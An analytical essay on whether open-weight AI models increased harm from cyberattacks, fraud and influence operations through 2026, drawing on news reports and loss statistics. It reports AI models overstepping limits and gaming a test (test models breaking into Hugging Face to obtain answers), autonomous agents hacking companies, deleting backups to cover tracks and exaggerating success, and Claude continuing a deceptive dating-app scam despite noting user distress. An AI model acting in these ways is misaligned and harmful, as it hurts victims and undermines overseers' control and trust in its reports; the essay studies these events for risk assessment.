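The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred methods. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters story, adds that a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one case the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched old records for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed.

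The agents may have exaggerated their success, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026) reports that NorForge independently confirmed only some of the results, including a working back door on the site of a large parts supplier. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The campaign was clearly real, but the figure of more than 100 hacked companies is an estimate.

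The harm is even less certain. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information, and Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much the hacker stole overall. According to Antipov, the hacker mainly wanted lasting access to the victims' systems, so the worst damage may come later. Another hacker whom Fagerland watched had already stolen many credit card details.

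Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, but he had no bills to check this against. That is about $4 for each site the agents attacked. At that price a hacker doesn't need to choose targets carefully, so small companies can't rely on being too unimportant to attack.

### Where was DeepSeek running?

NorForge inferred from the names of the agents' processes that the model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working with Claude Code. DeepSeek had launched this model about two weeks before the campaign, both as open weights and as a cheap hosted service (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). It's unclear whether the hacker used DeepSeek's own service or a private copy.

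The hacker seems more likely to have used the hosted service. The model has 552 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and $50 would buy about 83 million tokens (fragments of words) of output at DeepSeek's off-peak price. That is a lot of text for a day's work, even if some of the money went on text the agents had to read. But the hacker could also have rented a server or used someone else's.

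Markovic (2026) describes this last option in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Hackers sent it the full instructions telling an agent to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

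Claude Code's presence doesn't prove that a Claude model did any of the work, because Claude Code is a program that users can connect to other developers' models.

How much the published weights are to blame depends on whether the agents used DeepSeek's service or a private copy of the model. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and closed the account, and the hacker would have needed only a cheap, capable model, open or closed. If they used a private copy, publishing the weights took away DeepSeek's ability to stop them, which no other company had. Either way, the model was not GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so the campaign isn't evidence of how those three releases affected attacks.

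### Compared with earlier in the year

The closest comparison is with the DeepSeek agent that the Zhuhai hacker in Unit 42's report used in May. The agent failed to break in, but the security company Deepwatch points out that its research still helped him, since he quickly turned to manual attacks that worked. By the autumn, agents could break in without a person taking over the attack.

A better model is only one possible reason the autumn agents did better than the Zhuhai agent. The Zhuhai agent tried published attacks on targets that turned out not to be vulnerable to them, whereas the autumn agents spent about a day looking for weaknesses in each site they broke into. The autumn agents also used different software and attacked different kinds of systems. With more time and easier targets, the older model might have come closer to their results.

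Large automated campaigns also predated the summer releases. BestHub's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances* describes how the criminal behind the firewall campaign moved from partly manual testing to a fully automated system by February. But that campaign depended mostly on weak passwords. Finding flaws in one website after another takes more skill, so the attacks that did this are the best evidence that agents had improved.

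The security firm Gambit documented a series of attacks in September in which AI agents hit at least 25 companies and stole more than 600,000 credit card records. Antipov counts at least 27 companies over six days, and says that in one case the agents deleted 180 database tables, including backups, while trying to cover their tracks. The attackers used Hermes, Strix and Cairn, but these are programs for running agents, so their use doesn't establish whether the underlying model was open-weight.

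These attacks also weaken Cisco Talos's August conclusion that a hacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. If fewer than 100 characters of instructions are enough, skill may matter less than it did. But the hacker was not necessarily a beginner, since they knew which methods to suggest and ran 14 Cairn panels, though a careful professional would probably not have left the panels publicly accessible.

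### Black October

In the second half of October, serious flaws and break-ins became public so quickly that people began calling the month "Black October". The most important was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026), a software developer, writes in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security teams found the flaws and built working attacks with closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Auditors had reported one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left it alone, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. For that flaw, AI mainly helped by finding a way to exploit it.

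The teams were trying to help defenders, but news of the flaws leaked before the official fix was ready, and one company published fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official fix came out on 21 October. Many operators shut their servers down rather than wait. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had exploited the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and one network linked to the US government.

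Attackers could have used an open-weight model to turn the leaked information into an attack, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The same is true of most of the month's incidents.

Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated French summary of a newsletter, lists many of them. They include a compromised release of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and the discovery that the Indian company eMudhra had protected digital certificates with very weak keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher says Claude broke the keys in a single request, but anyone who examined keys that weak could probably have broken them.

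In the same month, an AI agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of its users and spent their money, and that some people lost as much as $1,700. It is unclear which model the agent used.

On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. Lambert mentions this alongside Black October but doesn't attribute it to AI. He adds that hackers were stealing huge sums from cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed, so the theft isn't evidence for either story without a known link to AI.

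| Incident | AI's known role | Was an open-weight model involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping-site campaign, from 25 September | Agents did nearly all the work | Probably, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; access unclear |
| Card thefts documented by Gambit, September | Agents carried out the attacks | Unclear |
| OpenCode, October | An agent attacked for days | Unclear |
| PHP2Shell, October | Closed models helped researchers find and exploit the flaws | Not in the discovery; unclear in the attacks |
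| GitLab flaw, October | Unclear | Unclear |
| LiteLLM, October | Unclear | Unclear |
| eMudhra, October | Claude reportedly broke the keys | No |
| Binance, October | None established | None established |

### Do more recorded flaws mean more danger?

Recorded flaws rose sharply before any of the three open-weight releases. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. GLM-5.2 didn't come out until mid-June.

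Defenders probably caused much of this increase. Anthropic had given the organisations with early access to Mythos up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Epoch AI can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from spending more on the search.

The increase continued. Clubic reported in November, citing figures from the security firm VulnCheck, that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that share holds, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before, roughly 1,400 compared with 700. The share could also rise as investigators discover attacks on flaws from the autumn.

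A rise in recorded flaws can leave customers safer or less safe, depending on whether they install the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws and attackers know about ten of them. Defenders find and repair 50, more or less at random, which probably include five of the attackers' ten. The official count rises by 50, but customers who install the repairs now face only five flaws that attackers can use. Attackers can learn about the other 45 by studying the published repairs, which leaves customers who haven't installed them exposed to 55.

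Updating promptly may not be enough to protect a server. In October GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and manage code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score that could let a stranger run code on customers' own GitLab servers (The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026)). The volunteer project Alpine Linux found that updating GitLab alone had not protected it, because the flaw was also in Ruby, a programming language GitLab relies on (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)). It rebuilt its server after someone tried to exploit the flaw.

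Silcock thinks defenders should assume a working attack exists as soon as anyone announces a fix. That may be too pessimistic for obscure software, but in the case of PHP2Shell, attacks began even before the fix came out.

Counts of ransomware victims, insurance claims and service outages would measure harm more directly than counts of recorded flaws do. But victims can take months to discover a break-in, and an outage may be a precaution, as many were during the PHP2Shell emergency. These counts wouldn't distinguish attacks that used open-weight models from those that used closed ones either.

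### What defenders gained

In the clearest case of an open-weight model helping a defender, the attackers were closed models that nobody had told to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the models inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

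Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. It then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped contain the attack. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, since investigating an attack can look much like carrying one out.

This is only one case, though, and there may be another remedy. A closed-model developer could give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That works for large organisations that can arrange access in advance, but an open-weight model is more useful to a small company that discovers an attack in the middle of the night.

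There are also signs that defenders can run out of flaws to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly searched it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos. Epoch AI reports that Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If other software can also reach the point where few flaws remain, the current rise in recorded flaws will eventually slow. But curl's maintainers are unusually careful, and much of the software that companies depend on has no comparable maintainers.

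### What else changed at the same time

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common mainly because AI tools have "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so. Closed models have improved as well as open ones. The programs for running agents have also spread, and a better program can make an existing model more dangerous even if the model's developer releases nothing new.

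Researchers were also looking harder. Fagerland began finding malicious Cairn panels around 2 October, and criminals may have been using Cairn for some time before that. People who search somewhere for the first time often find what looks like a sudden wave of activity, whether or not the activity is new.

Comparing growth rates would solve part of this problem. Suppose investigators recorded 100 break-ins with closed models before the summer and 200 after it, while the number with open-weight models rose from 10 to 30. Recorded attacks would have tripled with open-weight models and doubled with closed ones. The comparison would work even if investigators had missed most of the open-weight cases, as long as they missed the same share before and after. But that share may have risen, because criminals who move from hosted to private models become harder to detect. So far, too few of the autumn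 cases identify the model to make this comparison.

The releases were also too close together to separate their effects. GLM-5.3 came out about a month after Kimi K3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed about two weeks later. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due too late for it to have contributed to Black October as a downloaded model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) says Moonshot had promised them by 4 November.

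### Lambert has second thoughts

On 30 October, after the worst of the disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by his "more or less fine" verdict on an April leak of Mythos. But he was "nervous about it" and gave more credit to the AI safety people who had predicted a new era of instability. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He took reports that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign of "the system working", though they could equally mean that the system has little capacity left.

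His main remaining argument is that a criminal with a working exploit still has several steps to take before causing harm. His example is an Epoch AI exercise in which GLM-5.3 helped build a website that could steal files from visitors using a vulnerable version of Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the site online, attract such visitors, and find something valuable in their files. This is a fair point about the exercise, but criminals have long experience of luring people to harmful websites. The shopping-site campaign also suggests that agents can now do several of the steps between finding a flaw and getting into a company.

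Critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. He replied that what matters is how people hear a warning. How people heard the warnings may explain why officials became alarmed, but it's a poor way to score a forecast because it holds forecasters responsible for things they didn't say. Judged by the wording of the warnings, the critics are right about Anthropic's "could be severe" and wrong about Wiblin's "actual disaster". Mowshowitz's answer, that friendly testers had so far found most of the important holes first, is harder to dismiss. PHP2Shell fits it quite well, since friendly researchers found the flaws first and attackers still used them before the fix was out.

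So far, "acceleration" describes the autumn better than "disaster". PHP2Shell disrupted public services, but many of the shutdowns were precautions, and researchers had found the flaws with closed models. That falls short of repeated, lasting failures caused by attackers with near-frontier open-weight models. The shopping-site campaign is more worrying for Lambert's side, because the hacker may still have access to some of those companies, and nobody yet knows how the hacker will use it.

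## Has AI raised losses from fraud?

Fraud, unlike hacking, has yearly totals of victims' losses that go back to before anyone could download a fluent AI model. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Llama 2 in July 2023. If AI has made fraud much more profitable, losses should have grown faster after 2023 than before.

### American losses

The longest useful series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* gives total losses for 2019 to 2023, and a later FBI brochure gives $20.877 billion for 2025. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the 2025 figure was 26 per cent higher than the year before, which implies about $16.6 billion for 2024. The complaint counts for 2024 and 2025 are from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

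| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467,361 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
| 2021 | 847,376 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | +22% |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The totals include some crimes that aren't fraud, such as ransomware. Fraud alone came to about $17.7 billion in 2025.

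The annual growth rate of losses fell after 2023. Losses grew by an average of 37.5 per cent a year between 2019 and 2023 (a factor of 3.57 over four years), and by 29 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025 (a factor of 1.67 over two years).

That doesn't mean AI had no effect, because nobody knows how fast losses would have grown without it. Three simple guesses give quite different answers:

| Assumption about growth without AI | Expected losses in 2025 | Actual losses compared with that |
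|---|---|---|
| 37.5% a year, the 2019–2023 average | $23.6 billion | $2.7 billion lower |
| 22% a year, as in 2023 | $18.6 billion | $2.3 billion higher |
| $2.25 billion more each year, the 2019–2023 average | $17.0 billion | $3.9 billion higher |

The first guess is probably too high, since it includes the pandemic years, when much of life moved online. But we have no good reason to prefer the second to the third. Neither shows that AI caused the excess.

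Most of the growth in losses since 2023 came from a higher average loss per complaint. That average rose by 46 per cent in two years, from about $14,200 to $20,700, while the number of complaints rose by 15 per cent. If AI had mainly helped fraudsters to reach more people, I would have expected complaints to grow faster than the average loss, though AI may also help them to take more from each victim.

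### Complaints that mention AI

According to PPC Land, reported losses in the 2025 complaints that the FBI labelled as mentioning AI came to $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of the total.

| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
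| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.)

Suppose none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI. Taking it out of the 2025 total lowers growth since 2023 from 29 to 26 per cent a year, a small change. But if victims recognised AI in only a fifth of the cases where it made the difference, the true figure would be about $4.5 billion, and growth without AI would have been only 15 per cent a year. We can't tell from the label which of these is closer to the truth.

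### British losses

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* takes its figures directly from banks and card companies, so they don't depend on victims contacting the police. It separates unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen card details, from authorised fraud, where a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Authorised fraud is the better place to look for AI's effect because it depends on persuasion.

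| Year | Authorised fraud | All fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421 million | £1,205 million |
| 2021 | £583 million | £1,314 million |
| 2022 | £485 million | £1,212 million |
| 2023 | £460 million | £1,168 million |
| 2024 | £484 million | £1,228 million |
| 2025 | £576 million | £1,280 million |

There are no comparable figures for authorised fraud before 2020. From 2020 to 2023 total losses fell by 1 per cent a year (1,168 ÷ 1,205 = 0.97 over three years), and from 2023 to 2025 they rose by 4.7 per cent a year (1,280 ÷ 1,168 = 1.10 over two). Annual growth in losses from authorised fraud increased more, from 3 to 12 per cent.

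So growth accelerated in Britain while it slowed in the United States, although criminals in both countries had the same AI models. British losses in 2025 were still below their 2021 peak. Some of the recent rise may also come from earlier scams, because UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened.

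### What else moves the totals

Losses linked to cryptocurrency account for much of the American increase. ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams* (2024) gives the FBI's figure for 2023, and PPC Land gives $11.4 billion for 2025. The difference is about $5.8 billion of a total rise of $8.4 billion. Other losses grew by about 17 per cent a year.

Criminals like cryptocurrency because payments are fast and victims can't reverse them, which has nothing to do with AI. But subtracting cryptocurrency losses from the total wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because many of these scams involve weeks of conversation with the victim, and AI may be helping with that. The FBI attributes much of this fraud to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to work in scam compounds. Groups that don't pay their workers have less to gain from automating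 the work.

Recorded losses also leave out crimes that victims don't report. When the FBI got inside the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported the crime. If 20 per cent of all crimes were reported and that share rose to 25 per cent, recorded losses would go up by a quarter with no change in crime. Some victims can't report a fraud because they don't yet know about it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded.

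Victims also often can't tell that AI was involved, especially if it only wrote messages or cloned a voice on a bad phone line.

### The Arup video call

Individual cases can at least show which step AI performed. The best known is the deception of Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, that mentioned a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million). Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

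AI faked the faces and voices, which overcame suspicions that the message had raised. People still had to choose the company, study its staff and set up accounts to receive the money. The police didn't name the software, and both downloadable and commercial tools for this existed by then, so the case can't be counted as evidence about open-weight models.

Criminals had already stolen sums this large without fake video. In March 2023 an organisation in New York working on a construction project lost $50 million through business email compromise, twice as much as Arup lost. The FBI doesn't mention any AI use in that case. Banks froze about $46 million of the money. The FBI advises companies to confirm payment requests by calling a number they already know, which works just as well against a fake video call as against a fake email.

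### Dating apps full of machines

The scams chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one operation, run by an app studio in China. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude used more than 4,700 fake profiles to chat with at least 25,000 real people, mainly in the United States. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy more once they ran out.

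About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users on social media. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, and a third model made profile pictures. The studio's software also generated fake likes and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

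Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. Matching that would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day. This large saving in labour is the strongest evidence here that AI can change the economics of a scam. Anthropic does not say how much users lost, but buying extra messages probably cost them much less than a typical investment fraud costs its victims.

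Claude almost never refused, so the studio didn't need an open-weight model. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the payments. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A capable open-weight model could presumably have played the same parts. It would also have protected the studio from discovery by Anthropic, which found the operation and banned its accounts.

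### Where local models should matter most

Among frauds, voice cloning and romance scams should benefit most from cheap models run on a criminal's own computer. Cloning a voice doesn't take a near-frontier model, and a modest model can write the thousands of unremarkable messages a romance scam needs. A private copy has no usage fees and no provider watching for suspicious accounts.

British figures show little sign that voice cloning has raised losses from fraud. Between 2023 and 2025, losses from criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell from £11.6 million to £5.6 million, and losses from those posing as police or bank staff fell from £79 million to £56 million. Telephone banking fraud halved in 2025 alone, to the lowest level on record. Fewer people now bank by phone, but UK Finance also says that voice-recognition software, which good clones ought to defeat, still works well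 there. In the United States, victims who mentioned AI reported just over $5 million in losses from "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Many other victims may not have realised that the voice was fake.

Romance scam cases in Britain grew by 23 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, from 4,160 to 6,335, but they had already been growing by 21 per cent a year since 2020, so it is hard to see a break in the trend. The average loss fell from about £8,800 in 2023 to £6,200 in 2025, and more victims losing less each is what one would expect if scammers could hold conversations with less effort. The trend in investment scams did change. Losses from them jumped to £172 million in 2021, fell to £108 million by 2023 and then doubled to £221 million in 2025. UK Finance blames fraudulent adverts and social media posts, which AI may or may not have produced.

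Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) makes the most direct claim that criminals have moved to local models. The security company collected more than 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026, and its analysts say that criminals increasingly run models without safeguards on their own machines. The company doesn't estimate how many do so or how much they steal, and it sells the monitoring it recommends in response. Its claim also conflicts with Google's view that criminals mostly depend on established models. I don't think anyone has yet shown that a local model increased losses from either kind of fraud.

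### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At a steady growth rate, that would mean a rise of 34 per cent a year, with losses of about $22.2 billion in 2025. The FBI's total for 2025 was slightly lower, at $20.9 billion. Losses would now have to grow by 38 per cent a year to reach $40 billion in 2027.

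Even if the forecast came true, it would be a poor test of whether AI raises fraud losses. If losses just kept growing at their average rate from 2019 to 2023, they would reach about $45 billion in 2027. The forecast is below that, so losses could match it whether or not AI had any effect.

### Which story do the losses favour?

The loss figures slightly favour the defensive-diffusion story. Fluent open-weight text models had been available for almost two and a half years by the end of 2025, long enough for fraudsters to adopt them, and losses grew but not uncontrollably. There are also signs that defences stopped some of the additional scam attempts. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, writes in the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025, whereas confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by 7 per cent. The two figures cover different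 sets of institutions, so the gap is only suggestive.

Suppose supporters of the vulnerable-world story had given a 50 per cent chance to an unmistakable surge in fraud by 2025, and their opponents 30 per cent. They would then have given the absence of a surge chances of 50 and 70 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Even that may overstate the evidence against the story, because someone who fears that a few people will use AI to cause a catastrophe has no particular reason to expect a surge in romance scams.

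## Has AI made influence operations more effective?

Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Their effects cannot be added up the way fraud losses can. Fraud victims can usually say how much they lost, but someone who votes differently after reading a forged document may never learn that it was forged.

Warnings about AI propaganda often conflated three questions: how much propaganda people produce, how many people see it, and whether it changes anyone's beliefs or votes. AI has clearly increased production. Most of the audiences that investigators could measure were small, and there is hardly any evidence about whether it changed votes.

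### The "last human election"

Many people expected AI to transform the 2024 elections. The Abundance Institute's *Part V* quotes Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who claimed that "2024 will be the last human election". In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and thought AI was making them worse.

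In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared these fears with all 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* had collected from the year's elections. In 39 of them, nobody meant to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that something similar to each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor.

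The best-known case was a phone message in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an impersonator could have recorded the same message.

That is convincing for a single recording but less so for text in bulk, because hiring people to write thousands of articles in 20 languages would cost far more than a few hundred dollars. *WIRED* could also only list cases that someone had noticed, and a fake video of a president is easier to notice than an AI-written comment.

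The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion by counting viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. It found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and EU elections together (Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*). Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's finding that volumes in the American election were "far higher" but still "relatively moderate".

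Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024 (Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). His reasons were that AI produced only a small part of the misleading content and that the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

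This doesn't rule out small effects. Counting viral posts would not have revealed whether deepfakes changed one vote in a thousand, which could be enough to decide a very close race. But "the last human election" was a forecast of a much larger effect, and it was wrong.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the mild result. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deceiving people could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputations. If that is the main reason, 2024 is a weaker guide to the future, because foreign intelligence services have little to fear from lawsuits.

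### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Methods became more varied in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams built around elections, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that was harder to debunk. The wider range of methods doesn't show that more of these attempts worked.

For example, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news into articles for Russian outlets and spread fabricated claims about Moldovan President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic matched one Claude-written post to a Telegram message with about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority, though nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the propaganda.

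In 2026 a company in Istanbul used Claude to build a system for manipulating Malaysian politics. It combined voter records from all 222 constituencies with more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to real communities. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, so a large view count can come from the operators themselves.

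The known cases from the US midterms of November 2026 are attempts at influence made before the vote. In June OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for families' electricity bills. In October it exposed an Iranian campaign that dealt partly with American politics. Neither case can show whether AI changed a result.

### OpenAI's record

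OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. Ben Nimmo, its lead investigator, said then that AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public (2024)). By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including hackers and fraudsters. Nimmo still called the change "evolution, not revolution" (23ABC's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*).

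Many of the influence operations had almost no audience. In one that OpenAI linked to China, the only replies to a post often came from other accounts run by the same operators. A Russian campaign exposed in August 2026 included an elaborate website for a supposed expert community in Israel, with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. OpenAI thinks the campaign still reached relatively few people.

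The two campaigns in OpenAI's October 2026 report did better. Russian operatives working on Latin America used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Officials thought these claims worth answering, but that doesn't show that the public believed them.

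The same operatives apparently ran the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found. They told their superiors that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one of these events. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country (NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

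The school hoax relied on impersonating an official, which is a very old trick, and AI's known part in it was small. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of those reports they took credit for events they hadn't caused.

AI helped the Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read any given article. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago, an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing English. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media drew few likes, views or replies.

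### Reach came from radio stations and newsrooms

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content spreads. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform. One operation was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

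A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic ran the Category Four operation. He used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station reportedly founded in 2017 by the mercenary company Wagner. The station was on the air daily long before Claude existed, so AI filled the schedule of a station that already had an audience.

A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. It also had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest.

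| Operation | What AI produced | How it was distributed | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency | 8,913 or more articles | Its own sites and fake accounts | Little visible engagement |
| Kenyan operator | Posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers | Stayed within that network |
| Bangladeshi operator | At least 300 false stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos | Several channels; audience size unknown |
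| Iranian campaign, October 2026 | Polished articles and pitches | About a dozen real outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million followers |
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts | An established radio station | Daily broadcasts |

These ratings probably understate what the operators could have achieved. Anthropic sees operations while people are still preparing them, and in several cases it banned the accounts before the operators could build an audience. Someone running an open-weight model wouldn't have been interrupted this way.

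### CopyCop

The clearest case is CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that promotes Russian interests. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2024 Dougan denied that a group of his sites was part of a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

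Recorded Future, a security company, thinks CopyCop probably writes its articles with an altered version of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped to fund. The evidence comes from several places:

- One published article still contained a sentence from the model giving January 2023 as the end of its knowledge, which roughly fits the smallest Llama 3 models.
- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained of Western bias in AI models, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain models on.
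- An interview on French television showed one of his programs calling Ollama, which runs open-weight models.

None of this identifies the exact model. The two most likely candidates are versions that other people had already stripped of safeguards and published, so Dougan may not have needed to do much of that work himself.

With private hosting, no company could refuse his requests or close his account. CopyCop set up at least 300 sites in 2025, in languages that now included Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But private hosting didn't keep the network secret, because the sites had to be public and researchers could link them through shared servers. It also made the articles worse. Some ended with the model's remarks about its own rewriting or included its requests for more context. Recorded Future suspects that removing the safeguards had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.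 A model this small makes such mistakes anyway, and the open-weight models of late 2026 would probably make fewer.

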